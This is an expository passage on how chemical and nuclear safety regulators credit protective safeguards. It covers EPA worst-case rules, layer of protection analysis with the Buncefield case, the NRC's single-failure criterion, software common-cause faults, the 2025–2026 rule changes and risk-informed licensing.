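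Bhopal is good evidence that a single cause, in this case neglect, can make several safeguards unavailable at once. It is weaker evidence that a well-maintained scrubber deserves no credit. Bhopal also shows that passive mitigation may not suit the accident that happens, even if it cannot break down. A dike around the tank would have been useless because the gas escaped through a vent and never formed a pool.

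### The rule in late 2026

The credit rule has barely changed in 30 years. EPA last amended the worst-case section in 1999. Its 2024 amendments did not change the treatment of passive and active systems, and its February 2026 proposal would not either.

The 2024 amendments mostly added duties for processes in Programs 2 and 3. By May 10, 2027, for example, operators must provide backup power for release-monitoring equipment. Some Program 3 operators must also study safer technologies. The February proposal would drop the backup power requirement and limit the technology study to new processes. EPA argues that no specific data show that the current standards reduce accidents, and it estimates net savings of about $240 million a year. Only about $0.3 million of that comes from backup power. Dropping the requirement seems a poor way to save money, since a scrubber triggered by a gas detector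 is useless if the detector has lost power.

The proposal ranks safeguards differently from the worst-case rule. In the technology study, operators would have to consider safer substances and designs first, then passive measures, then active ones, and finally procedures. The worst-case rule counts a written limit on quantity, which is a procedure, but does not count active systems. The two orders are compatible if the limit is treated as a way of reducing the hazard, but it still depends on staff to follow it.

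The proposal would also fix cross-references that EPA failed to update in 2024, when it inserted new paragraphs into the section that defines the three programs. Read literally, the definitions of Programs 2 and 3 now refer to compliance deadlines instead of the entry test for Program 1.

EPA took comments on its proposed changes to the Risk Management Program until May 11, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Extends Comment Period for Proposed Risk Management Program Updates* (2026). In late September Earthjustice, which opposes the changes, still described them as a proposal. If EPA adopts them, a dike will earn the same credit as before, but the credit will help the operator less, because qualifying for Program 1 will remove fewer duties.

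## How much risk reduction may one protective layer claim?

Engineers usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to give partial credit to an active system such as a scrubber. According to Chambers (2020), *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, developed LOPA with Dow and other companies in the 1990s.

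British regulators accept LOPA as evidence that a fuel depot has enough protection. The main guidance is the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which regulators, companies and trade unions wrote after an explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005. Upper-tier operators include their LOPA results in the safety reports that the Seveso Directive requires.

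### A worked example

The analyst picks one accident, such as petrol overflowing from a storage tank and exploding, and lists the *initiating events* that could start it. For each of these, the calculation is:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × P1 × P2 × P3 …

Each P is the probability that one layer of protection fails when needed. The analyst adds up the results for all the initiating events and compares the total with a target. (A full probabilistic risk assessment would cover the whole plant.)

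Suppose a worker sends petrol to a nearly full tank about once in ten years. Three layers could prevent an overflow. The tank's gauge sets off an alarm, and an operator in the control room stops the flow. A second worker checks the level at the tank. An automatic trip closes a valve if the level gets too high. If each layer fails one time in ten, overflows would occur 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times per year, or once in 10,000 years.

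Now suppose the alarm and the trip use the same sensor. If the sensor sticks, both fail, so the analyst may count them as only one layer, and the frequency rises to 0.001 per year. If the stuck sensor also starts the accident, neither layer counts. The table compares these cases with a target of 0.00001 per year, assuming the sensor also sticks once in ten years.

| Situation | Layers that count | Accidents per year | Gap to the target | An added layer may fail at most |
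| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm, check and trip are separate | 3 | 0.0001 | Factor of 10 | 1 time in 10 |
| Alarm and trip share a sensor | 2 | 0.001 | Factor of 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| They share a sensor, and its failure starts the accident | 1 | 0.01 | Factor of 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 |

In the second case, the operator could either add a very reliable fourth layer or give the trip a separate sensor and upgrade it so that it fails one time in 100. The separate sensor would recover the lost credit and leave a tenfold gap, which the upgrade would close.

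Removing a whole credit for one shared part is a little harsh. Suppose the shared sensor accounts for half of each device's 10% chance of failure. The alarm and trip then fail together about 5% of the time, which is half the 10% figure the rule gives but five times the 1% an analyst would get by multiplying the two chances. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows some credit for layers that are not completely separate, but only with a much more detailed analysis of how each part can fail.

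The target depends on how many people the accident could kill. The group treats a frequency below 0.00001 per year as broadly acceptable for an accident that kills one person, but the threshold for 11 to 50 deaths is 100 times lower.

Analysts can also multiply the estimated accident frequency by the probability of conditions required for the accident, such as a source of ignition or someone nearby. In Chambers's petrol tank example, an explosion requires calm weather, which has a probability of 3%. Including this probability lowers the estimated frequency by a factor of 33, so the weather receives more credit than any of the safeguards.

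### What counts as a layer

The international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants is IEC 61511. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A discussion of some common pitfalls in the application of layer of*, quote its four tests for a layer:

- It must be specific, meaning that its designers intended it to prevent or limit the accident in question. A containment wall around a petrol tank may protect groundwater, but it will not stop a cloud of vapor from forming.
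- It must be independent of the other layers. The Process Safety Leadership Group adds that it must be independent of the initiating event.
- It must be dependable, so its designers have to deal with design faults as well as random breakdowns.
- It must be auditable, so that someone can regularly check that it still works.

The group also requires a layer to work without help from any other layer. The layer must detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also includes the operator who hears it and the valve or pump that stops the flow.

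Leaving enough time to respond is often the hardest part. In one of the group's examples, the petrol in a tank rises 2.43 meters per hour during filling. Based on timed exercises, the company allows staff ten minutes to respond to the final alarm, so it sets the alarm 0.4 meters below the overflow level. If staff needed 20 minutes, the tank would overflow even if the alarm worked.

### The usual credits

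A safety instrumented system combines a sensor, a controller and a device such as a valve to bring the plant to a safe state. IEC 61511 sorts these systems' functions into safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Protection | Probability of failure when needed | Reduces risk by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary control system, or an alarm with operator response | 0.1 at best | Up to 10 |
| Automatic trip that does not comply with IEC 61511 | 0.1 at best | Up to 10 |
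| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The limit of ten for alarms also appears in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Operators can be part of a SIL 1 system, but the Process Safety Leadership Group thinks they are unlikely to be able to be part of a system with a higher SIL.

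An ordinary control system can also start an accident by failing. The analyst may not assume that it has dangerous failures less often than about once in 11 years, even if the site's records show a lower rate. The group explains that companies may change such a system without the checks that IEC 61511 requires, so a good record may not last. The Basel Committee likewise no longer lets banks set their own haircuts.

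Duplicating equipment adds less protection when the duplicates depend on a shared component. In an example with invented failure rates, the group calculates that a system with one sensor and one valve fails 0.38% of the time. With two of each, it still fails 0.11% of the time, and about two-thirds of those failures come from the controller that both pairs share.

### Proof testing

A trip may wait for years before anyone needs it, and in the meantime it can break without any visible sign. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* calls these failures undetected. Operators find them with a proof test, which checks whether the system would still work. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a simple formula for the average probability of failure:

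P = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault occurs, on average, halfway between tests and goes unnoticed until the next one. It assumes that repairs are quick and that the plant rarely needs the system.

Suppose a trip develops a dangerous fault about once in 60 years. With a test every year, its probability of failure is 0.8%, which is in the SIL 2 band. With a test every two years, the probability rises to 1.7%, which is only SIL 1. An operator that skips every second test therefore loses a band of credit without changing any equipment.

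The test must also be thorough. If it misses a fifth of the possible faults, those faults accumulate until someone replaces the equipment. Over a 20-year life they would add 3.3 percentage points to the average probability of failure, so even yearly tests would leave the trip in SIL 1. The Process Safety Leadership Group therefore wants tests to cover the whole system where practicable, from liquid touching the sensor to the valve closing. HSE's *Discipline guidance* tells assessors to look in the safety report for the test frequency and how the operator derived it.

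### Buncefield

On the night of December 10, 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at Buncefield, north of London. The tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., according to *Buncefield*, the official account by the major-hazard regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority. Three alarms depended on the gauge, so none of them sounded. An independent switch that should have closed the valves automatically also failed. The tank began to overflow at about 5:37, and more than 250,000 liters of petrol had escaped by the time the vapor exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

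An analyst who counted the three alarms and the switch as four layers, each worth a factor of ten, would have claimed a factor of 10,000. Under the LOPA rules only the switch could count, because the accident began with a fault in the gauge. The switch did not work that night because the contractor's proof testing, which was supposed to reveal hidden faults, had left one behind. The switch's test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position after testing, but the contractor's staff did not fit the padlock, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

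The gauge had also stuck intermittently since August, and neither the site's managers nor the contractor responded effectively. A LOPA that assumed one gauge failure every ten years would have been badly wrong by the autumn. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

### What the regulator found in companies' calculations

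After the explosion, a joint task group proposed LOPA as the common method for deciding how reliable a tank's overfill protection should be. Companies had until June 2007 to complete their assessments. UKOPA (2008), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, reported that regulators had found fundamental errors in a sample of them.

HSE then gave 15 LOPA studies to its laboratory, which examined seven in detail. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) reports the results. Many studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often appeared in more than one layer. Most gave the gauge and the operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1 each, copied from the standard without evidence that it suited the site. Studies of deliveries by ship left out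 the reliability of the ship's pumps and of the radios staff would use to stop them.

Some studies counted the same fact several times. A site with few staff might claim a low chance that anyone would be near the explosion, and then cite the same low staffing as a reason a death was unlikely. One study claimed a factor of five for staff training and a factor of two for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these gave a factor of ten, as much credit as a complete layer, but the reviewers said neither should count.

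The estimated frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.0002 to 11.8 per year, a factor of about 50,000 for broadly similar tanks. Part of this difference probably arises because analysts can count a worker's check either as a separate layer or as a reason the initiating event is rare. But only one study tested how much its result depended on its assumptions, and it varied only one of them.

The reviewers saw only what companies had submitted, so some apparent errors may reflect poor documentation. Not all the errors favored the companies. The study that took credit for training also assumed that its gauge would fail every two years, which the reviewers considered too cautious.

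After the 2009 guidance, regulators requested studies from the 50 British sites with large petrol tanks for a second review. Chambers and Pearson report that some of these studies had better evidence, but they still found many of the same mistakes. In one study, two workers checked the level in a tank. The analyst assumed that each would make a mistake one time in 1,000 and multiplied the two figures to get one in a million. HSE's specialists considered one in 1,000 very low even for a single worker. The two also worked at the same site and might well make the same mistake, so the second check could reduce the risk very little. An engineer at another company did not know where its error rates had come from, only that the company had always used them.

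A less obvious mistake is to analyze each initiating event separately and design for the worst one. Chambers shows the effect using a tank with a target accident rate of 0.1 per million years.

| Initiating event | Accidents per million years | An added layer may fail at most | SIL needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 3.3 | 3.0% of the time | 1 |
| Staff select the wrong tank | 6.0 | 1.7% | 1 |
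| Staff miscalculate the free space | 6.0 | 1.7% | 1 |
| Ship delivers too much | 6.0 | 1.7% | 1 |
| Inlet valve fails to close | 0.7 | 15% | None |
| All five together | 21.9 | 0.46% | 2 |

Each calculation on its own suggests that SIL 1 or less is enough, but the tank needs SIL 2 because any of the five events could make it overflow.

### Are rough numbers better than judgment alone?

LOPA's defenders can reply that a rough estimate is better than an engineer's unaided judgment. The reviewers could find the double counting because the analysts had written down each credit. An engineer who just declares a tank safe gives reviewers much less to check. Simple versions of LOPA also use cautious rounding, and companies often use them only to decide which hazards need closer study.

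The studies' recommendations were better than their calculations. Eleven of the 15 studies in the first review arrived at a target of SIL 2 despite very different inputs, and Chambers and colleagues thought the consultants were generally right to recommend more reliable systems. But this is only weak support for LOPA. The official investigation had already called for high-integrity overfill protection, so the consultants may have known roughly what answer to expect. The reviewers also did not compare LOPA with judgment alone.

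The Process Safety Leadership Group combined LOPA with a fixed minimum. Its guidance requires at least SIL 1 for overfill protection on large petrol tanks, however favorable the calculation. The Basel Committee's floor on risk-weighted assets limits banks' models in much the same way. In *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Azarm and Khericha (2020) found that the chemical industry, civil aviation, rail and NASA all use risk estimates to supplement fixed safety requirements rather than replace them.

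## What must a reactor's safety systems withstand before they count?

Nuclear regulators started with fixed requirements and added risk estimates later. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes these requirements and checks each applicant's safety analysis. Its basic design criteria date from 1971, before anyone had published a full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor.

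### Design-basis accidents

Engineers call the safety analysis deterministic because the applicant assumes that each accident on a set list happens, however unlikely. These *design-basis accidents* include breaks in the pipes that carry cooling water to the reactor. Appendix A to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, defines the largest break as a complete rupture of the biggest pipe, with water pouring out of both ends.

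The applicant also has to make pessimistic assumptions. Under the traditional method for a pipe break, the reactor is running 2% above its licensed power when the pipe breaks, and the fuel then gives off 20% more heat than a 1971 industry standard predicted. The emergency cooling must still keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F. (Since 1988, applicants have been able to use a more realistic model if they account for its uncertainty.)

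In this calculation, the applicant can generally take credit only for *safety-related* equipment, also called safety-grade. Under Appendix A, such equipment must withstand:

- the worst earthquakes, floods and storms in the area's historical record, with a margin because the record is short and imprecise;
- the accident itself, including heat, steam, radiation, flying debris and broken pipes that whip around;
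- for the protection system, which detects trouble and starts the other safety systems, the loss of its own power. It should then fail into a safe state. In many reactors, for example, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods in and stops the chain reaction.

The owner must also build this equipment under a quality assurance program, test it, and keep records for the life of the plant. An ordinary pump of the same model gets no credit without this evidence, even though it would probably work. The EPA likewise counts a dike only if it would survive the event that causes the release, but it lets the operator judge this, while the NRC reviews the evidence itself before it grants a license.

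The rules are looser for some rarer events outside the design basis, such as the loss of all alternating-current power. For these, applicants can generally use realistic assumptions and count ordinary equipment that the event would not disable. EPA, by contrast, counts fewer safeguards in its rare worst case. The NRC requires the strongest proof for the accidents a plant is more likely to face. Demanding safety-grade equipment for every conceivable accident would be extremely expensive.

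### Levels of defense in depth

Emergency cooling is only one part of *defense in depth*, the use of several successive protections so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) says the idea came from military strategy and traces it in American nuclear documents back to 1957. It also reports that the NRC has not defined the idea consistently. A common version has five levels, which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out in 1996.

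| Level | What it is for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Well-made pipes with large safety margins |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Controls that reduce power when a pump stops |
| 3 | Control design-basis accidents | Emergency cooling pumps |
| 4 | Limit the damage if an accident goes beyond the design basis | Portable pumps, filtered vents |
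| 5 | Protect the public after a large release | Evacuation |

Design-basis analysis mainly tests level 3. Even if the result is good, the owner must still provide the other levels, so a plant with excellent emergency pumps still needs an emergency plan.

### The single-failure criterion

Within a level, the main test is the single-failure criterion. In Appendix A, a single failure is an occurrence that stops a component from doing its safety job, and it still counts as one failure if it disables several components. A system passes if it can do its job after any one active component fails, assuming the passive components work, and after any one passive component fails, assuming the active ones work. Active components, such as pumps and most valves, have to move or change state, unlike passive ones such as pipes and tanks.

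The test is less strict for passive parts of fluid systems, such as pipes and tanks. Applicants must assume passive failures in electrical systems, such as a broken cable, but the conditions for assuming them in fluid systems are "under development," according to a footnote in Appendix A. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted Appendix A in 1971, and the footnote was still there when CustomsMobile last checked the text in August 2026. NRC staff explained in 1977 that most passive failures in fluid systems were too unlikely to assume on top of the accident itself. EPA similarly prefers passive mitigation, although passive parts such as pipes can still corrode.

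Suppose a cooling system needs one working pump. Each pump fails to start 1% of the time, and each power supply fails 0.5% of the time.

| Design | Pumps left after the worst single failure | Passes? | Chance of no cooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pump, one power supply | 0 | No | 1.5% |
| Two pumps, one shared supply | 0 | No | 0.51% |
| Three pumps, one shared supply | 0 | No | 0.50% |
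| Two pumps, each with its own supply | 1 | Yes | 0.022% |
| The same, but 5% of each train's failures also disable the other | 1 | Yes | 0.095% |

If a safety system has only one pump, the applicant must assume that the pump fails. The system therefore needs a second *train*, a complete set of pump, valves and power that can do the job alone. If the two pumps share a power supply, its failure stops both, so adding a third pump on the same supply makes almost no difference.

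Even two separate trains may be too few, because the accident does not count as the single failure. If one train delivers its water through the pipe that broke, the accident disables that train, and the applicant must still assume that the other one fails. Protection systems also need spare channels so that staff can test them while the reactor runs. Many have four channels, any two of which can shut the reactor down, so they still work when one channel is out for testing and another is broken.

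The criterion amounts to a 100% haircut on whichever component matters most. A reviewer can apply it to a design without knowing any failure rates, which was a great advantage when reactors were new. But it ignores how reliable the parts are. Two independent pumps that each fail 10% of the time, and so both fail 1% of the time, would pass, while a single pump that fails only 0.1% of the time would not.

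### What the criterion misses

In the last row of the table, some failures affect both trains, perhaps because the same technician set up both pumps wrongly. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or defect disables several mitigants at once. It makes the loss of cooling more than four times as likely, but the design still passes. The definition of a single failure covers one event that disables several components, but an applicant can trace only the connections it knows about. Appendix A lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" among the matters its requirements do not yet fully address.

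Three accidents show different gaps.

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around cables and set fire to the foam seal. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including those of safety systems that were supposed to be separate, and Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling. Operators kept the fuel covered with pumps that were not part of that system. The NRC later required many plants to separate redundant cables with fire barriers, or with 20 feet of clear space plus fire detectors and automatic extinguishing systems.

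At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started automatically. But a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, and the operators believed it was shut. They also misread a high water level in one vessel as a sign that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency flow. About half of the core melted. The emergency cooling could have coped with the stuck valve, but the safety analysis had not considered that operators might turn down working equipment.

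The earthquake of March 2011 cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high hit the plant, whose owner had planned for about 6 meters. The flood left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators able to supply power. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building. Three reactor cores melted. More generators in the same basements would not have helped, because the flood would have disabled them too.

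These cases are weak evidence against redundancy itself, because hardly anyone outside the plant hears about it when one pump fails and its twin starts. The accidents show that spare equipment needs to be separate and, ideally, of a different kind. Drouin and colleagues make the same point with the example of a ship, which is safer with several engines than with one, and safer still with a mix of nuclear steam and diesel engines.

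### Identical software

Older protection systems use relays and analog circuits, whose parts usually wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, but every copy has the same mistakes. Suppose four computers run the same program, which has a bug that appears only when the pressure falls unusually fast. In an accident, all four receive similar readings and may fail together. The extra computers protect against a broken circuit board, but not against this bug.

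A bug can also start equipment when it isn't needed, or start only part of it. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which tells staff how to review digital systems, warns that a partial start with a false signal of success may be worse than no start, because operators could take longer to understand and correct the problem.

NRC staff propose policies in numbered papers called SECYs, and the commissioners reply in staff requirements memoranda, or SRMs. SECY-93-087, from April 1993, covered shared faults in digital systems. The commissioners replied that July. They treated these faults as beyond the design basis, so applicants could analyze them with realistic assumptions. But they still had to consider a shared fault during each accident in their safety analyses. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a *diverse* backup, one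 different enough that the same fault was unlikely to affect it.

The NRC has since made this policy more flexible. In 2018, SECY-18-0090 matched the amount of analysis to the importance of the system. A fault in the system that shuts down the reactor matters more than one in the control room's air conditioning, because plant staff can cool the room in other ways or shut the plant down. In August 2022, the NRC staff asked in SECY-22-0076 to let applicants use risk estimates as well, possibly to justify a design without an automatic backup. The commissioners agreed, with some edits, in SRM-SECY-22-0076 in May 2023.

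An applicant can now show that a shared fault is reasonably prevented, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds little risk. A diverse backup is still required if the fault is a significant risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate. The risk option is difficult to use because, as the NRC acknowledges, traditional design analysis cannot predict how often these faults will occur. One solution is to assume that the fault occurs and calculate whether the plant would still be safe enough.

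### How to rule out a shared fault

Reviewers can drop a shared fault from the analysis if the digital system is internally diverse. Each part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could disable the function, or engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all of them. This goes further than LOPA's rule against shared sensors because it covers the tools used to build and maintain the equipment.

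Testing can also rule out a fault, but only for very simple systems, because the tests must cover every combination of inputs, every sequence of those combinations and every path through the program. A system with 20 on/off inputs has about a million combinations. At a thousand tests per second, checking each combination once would take about 17 minutes, but checking every sequence of three would take about 36 million years.

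Diversity is hard to prove too. Two teams may write different programs from the same faulty specification, and experiments have found that programmers working independently sometimes make the same mistakes. Diversity can be scored numerically, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

Applicants can propose other measures with justification, such as a timer that is independent of the system's software and puts the equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding. For less important systems, an applicant may instead argue that a shared fault is sufficiently unlikely, based on the design, the quality of the development process and past experience. The NRC does not accept this kind of argument on its own for the most important systems.

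### When an operator can be the backup

The NRC accepts manual action by operators as the diverse backup if they can act in time and the same fault is unlikely to disable the displays and controls they would use. The equipment must be good enough to work reliably under accident conditions, but it does not have to be safety-related.

NRC reviewers compare the time a given accident allows operators to act with the time they need, and look more closely when the margin is less than about 30 minutes. If the crew has 40 minutes to start a pump and needs 15, the margin is 25 minutes, so reviewers would give extra scrutiny to the claim that the crew can start it in time.

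The control room must also have independent displays and controls for the most important functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core, unless the applicant shows that another approach is equally safe. The Three Mile Island accident is a good argument for this rule because it showed that misleading instruments can lead operators to make an accident worse.

LOPA normally lets an operator's response to an alarm reduce the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most, while the NRC may accept the operator's response as the only protection against a software fault. The operator is needed only if an accident and a shared software fault happen together, so the NRC's allowance is less generous than it sounds.

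### The argument about cost

Plant owners have long complained that these requirements make digital upgrades slow and expensive. A diverse backup is one more system to design, license and maintain, and it can start equipment by mistake. Owners who put off an upgrade have to keep old analog equipment running, often with scarce spare parts. A strict rule could therefore make some plants less safe.

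The staff has responded by keeping the requirement and adding cheaper ways to meet it. For instance, many plants already have a separate system for shutting down the reactor if the normal one fails. An owner can count it as the diverse backup if the same fault would not disable both. This addresses the cost of new hardware fairly well, but it probably does less for predictability, because reviewers have to judge many of the alternatives case by case.

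### The rule overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations. The single-failure criterion is still in Appendix A, but it is becoming easier to avoid. In March 2026, the NRC announced Part 53, an optional licensing route that relies more on risk analysis. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* describes Part 53 as a departure from the single-failure criterion.

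A broader proposal followed on July 1. NRC (2026) quotes its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism." Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an applicant could depart from the criteria in Appendix A by justifying the departure in its application instead of requesting a separate exemption. The NRC's summary mentions no change to the definition of a single failure, but some of the criteria an applicant could depart from impose the single-failure test. If the NRC reviews the justification as it does now, which it says it would, the change would mainly reduce paperwork.

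The proposal would also make the list of accidents less fixed. Applicants now have to analyze a control rod that shoots out of the core or drops from it, but they could propose a different accident that suits their design. Draft guidance would sort events by how often they start:

| Estimated frequency of the initiating event | Category | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least once in 10,000 years | Design basis | Pessimistic assumptions, safety-related equipment |
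| Between once in 10,000 and once in a million years | Beyond the design basis | Realistic assumptions; ordinary equipment counts if the event would not disable it |
| Less than once in a million years | Not credible | None, unless another rule requires it |

Applicants would have to use the upper end of an event's estimated frequency range when deciding whether it belongs in the design basis. An event with a best estimate of once in 30,000 years would stay in the design basis if it could plausibly happen once in 8,000. Better data could therefore move an event into a category with lighter requirements by narrowing that range, even if the best estimate did not change.

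The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards broadly supports the plan but wants more safeguards. Its letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), warns that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities. The committee also questions a statement in the draft guidance that a reactor which complies with Part 50 automatically has adequate defense in depth. It agrees that this is true of the large water-cooled reactors for which the rules were written. It is not convinced about new designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating experience, and suggests that some of them need a separate assessment. This seems right, because several of the existing rules came from experience with the older reactors.

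A second proposal, in September, covers earthquake design, control room staffing and reporting, among other things. The changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) do not include the single-failure criterion. The July proposal was still not final in late October, when the NRC completed a separate rule that lets applicants support their case with test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) called that rule the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the president's order.

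## When can probability estimates relax a nuclear requirement?

The owner of an American reactor can ask the NRC to relax a requirement by showing that the change would add very little risk. The main evidence is usually a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which covers far more accidents than the design-basis list and estimates how often each would happen. A more reliable pump gets more credit in a PRA, but not under the single-failure criterion.

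### How a PRA produces a number

The main result is the *core damage frequency*, which NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) defines as the frequency of accidents that leave the core uncovered, with no prospect of covering it with water again soon.

Analysts start with an initiating event and draw an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power once in 25 years. Two emergency diesel generators should then supply electricity. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core.

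| Emergency generators | Steam-driven pump | Outcome | Times per million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one works (99.8%) | Not needed | Core stays cool | 39,920 |
| Both fail (0.2%) | Works (95%) | Core stays cool | 76 |
| Both fail (0.2%) | Fails (5%) | Core damage | 4 |

The 0.2% comes from a *fault tree*, which traces a system's failure back to the failures of its parts. If each generator is unavailable 4% of the time, both are unavailable by coincidence 0.16% of the time. The analyst adds 0.04% for common-cause failures, such as contaminated fuel in both tanks.

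Analysts estimate equipment failure rates from tests and repair records at many plants, and can adjust those rates for a particular plant's history. Estimates of human error rely more on judgment about training, stress and the time available.

A full PRA adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences, including ones that begin with fires, floods or earthquakes. A further stage estimates the *large early release frequency*, which is how often accidents would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate.

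### From the Reactor Safety Study to the 1995 policy

The NRC published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The study estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation and found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that the rules mainly addressed. Three years later, a review group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

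Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident supported the study's conclusions about which accidents mattered, though it did not vindicate the study's total. The NRC's *No Undue Risk* describes how the accident turned the agency's attention to severe accidents, human factors and new ways to assess accidents.

In 1986 the NRC's commissioners set safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces. In August 1995 they adopted a policy of using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the deterministic rules and defense in depth. Its intended uses included reducing unnecessary conservatism and supporting new requirements.

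The 1999 paper explained the limits of this policy. A *risk-based* decision rests only on the numerical results of a risk assessment, while a *risk-informed* decision also considers other factors. The commissioners declined to endorse risk-based decisions because PRAs were too uncertain, particularly about accidents nobody had thought of.

### The tests for a change

The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998, as it announced in *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998). The current version is NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It sets out five principles for a change to a plant's licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments that the plant must meet:

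- The change complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defense in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
- The owner monitors the effects of the change.

For the fourth principle, the guide divides increases in risk into three regions. The figures below are per million years of operation, so 1 means 0.000001 per year.

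| Region | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| III | Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| II | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the plant's totals are reasonably shown to be below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early releases |
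| I | More than 10 | More than 1 | Does not normally consider it |

A change has to satisfy both sets of limits. The boundaries are deliberately imprecise, and the closer a result is to one, the more detail the NRC wants. An owner whose result falls in Region II may argue for treatment under Region III, for example because the model leaves out a benefit. But an owner with permission to approve certain changes itself is not allowed to use such arguments to exceed the limits.

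Many small increases could add up to a large one. Ten changes that each add 0.9 would all fall in Region III, but together they would add 9. The NRC therefore expects the decision process to track their cumulative effect.

An owner may also combine several changes in one request, so that a reduction in risk from one offsets an increase from another. But it should not accept more risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. This is presumably because the NRC has less confidence in the estimates for rare events.

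The NRC acknowledges in the guide that it could, in theory, let owners drop any measure that is not needed for adequate protection and that either does little to reduce risk or costs more than its benefits justify. It instead allows only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

### Less paperwork for less important equipment

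Owners can also use PRA to decide how much proof of quality each piece of equipment needs. The NRC calls the extra quality requirements for safety-related equipment *special treatment*. Under 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary rule from 2004, an owner can sort equipment by its importance to safety as well as by its traditional label.

| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
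| Safety-related | Full special treatment | Exempt from most special treatment |
| Not safety-related | Some added requirements | No added requirements |

Analysts measure a component's importance partly by how much of the core damage frequency involves its failure, and how much that frequency would rise if the component never worked. In the industry's standard method, a component is a candidate for high significance if its failure contributes more than 0.5% of the core damage frequency, or if the frequency would more than double without it. A panel of plant experts then reviews the results and considers defense in depth.

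A safety-related valve of low significance must still be able to perform its function, but the rule requires less evidence that it can. The owner can buy and maintain it more like an ordinary industrial valve.

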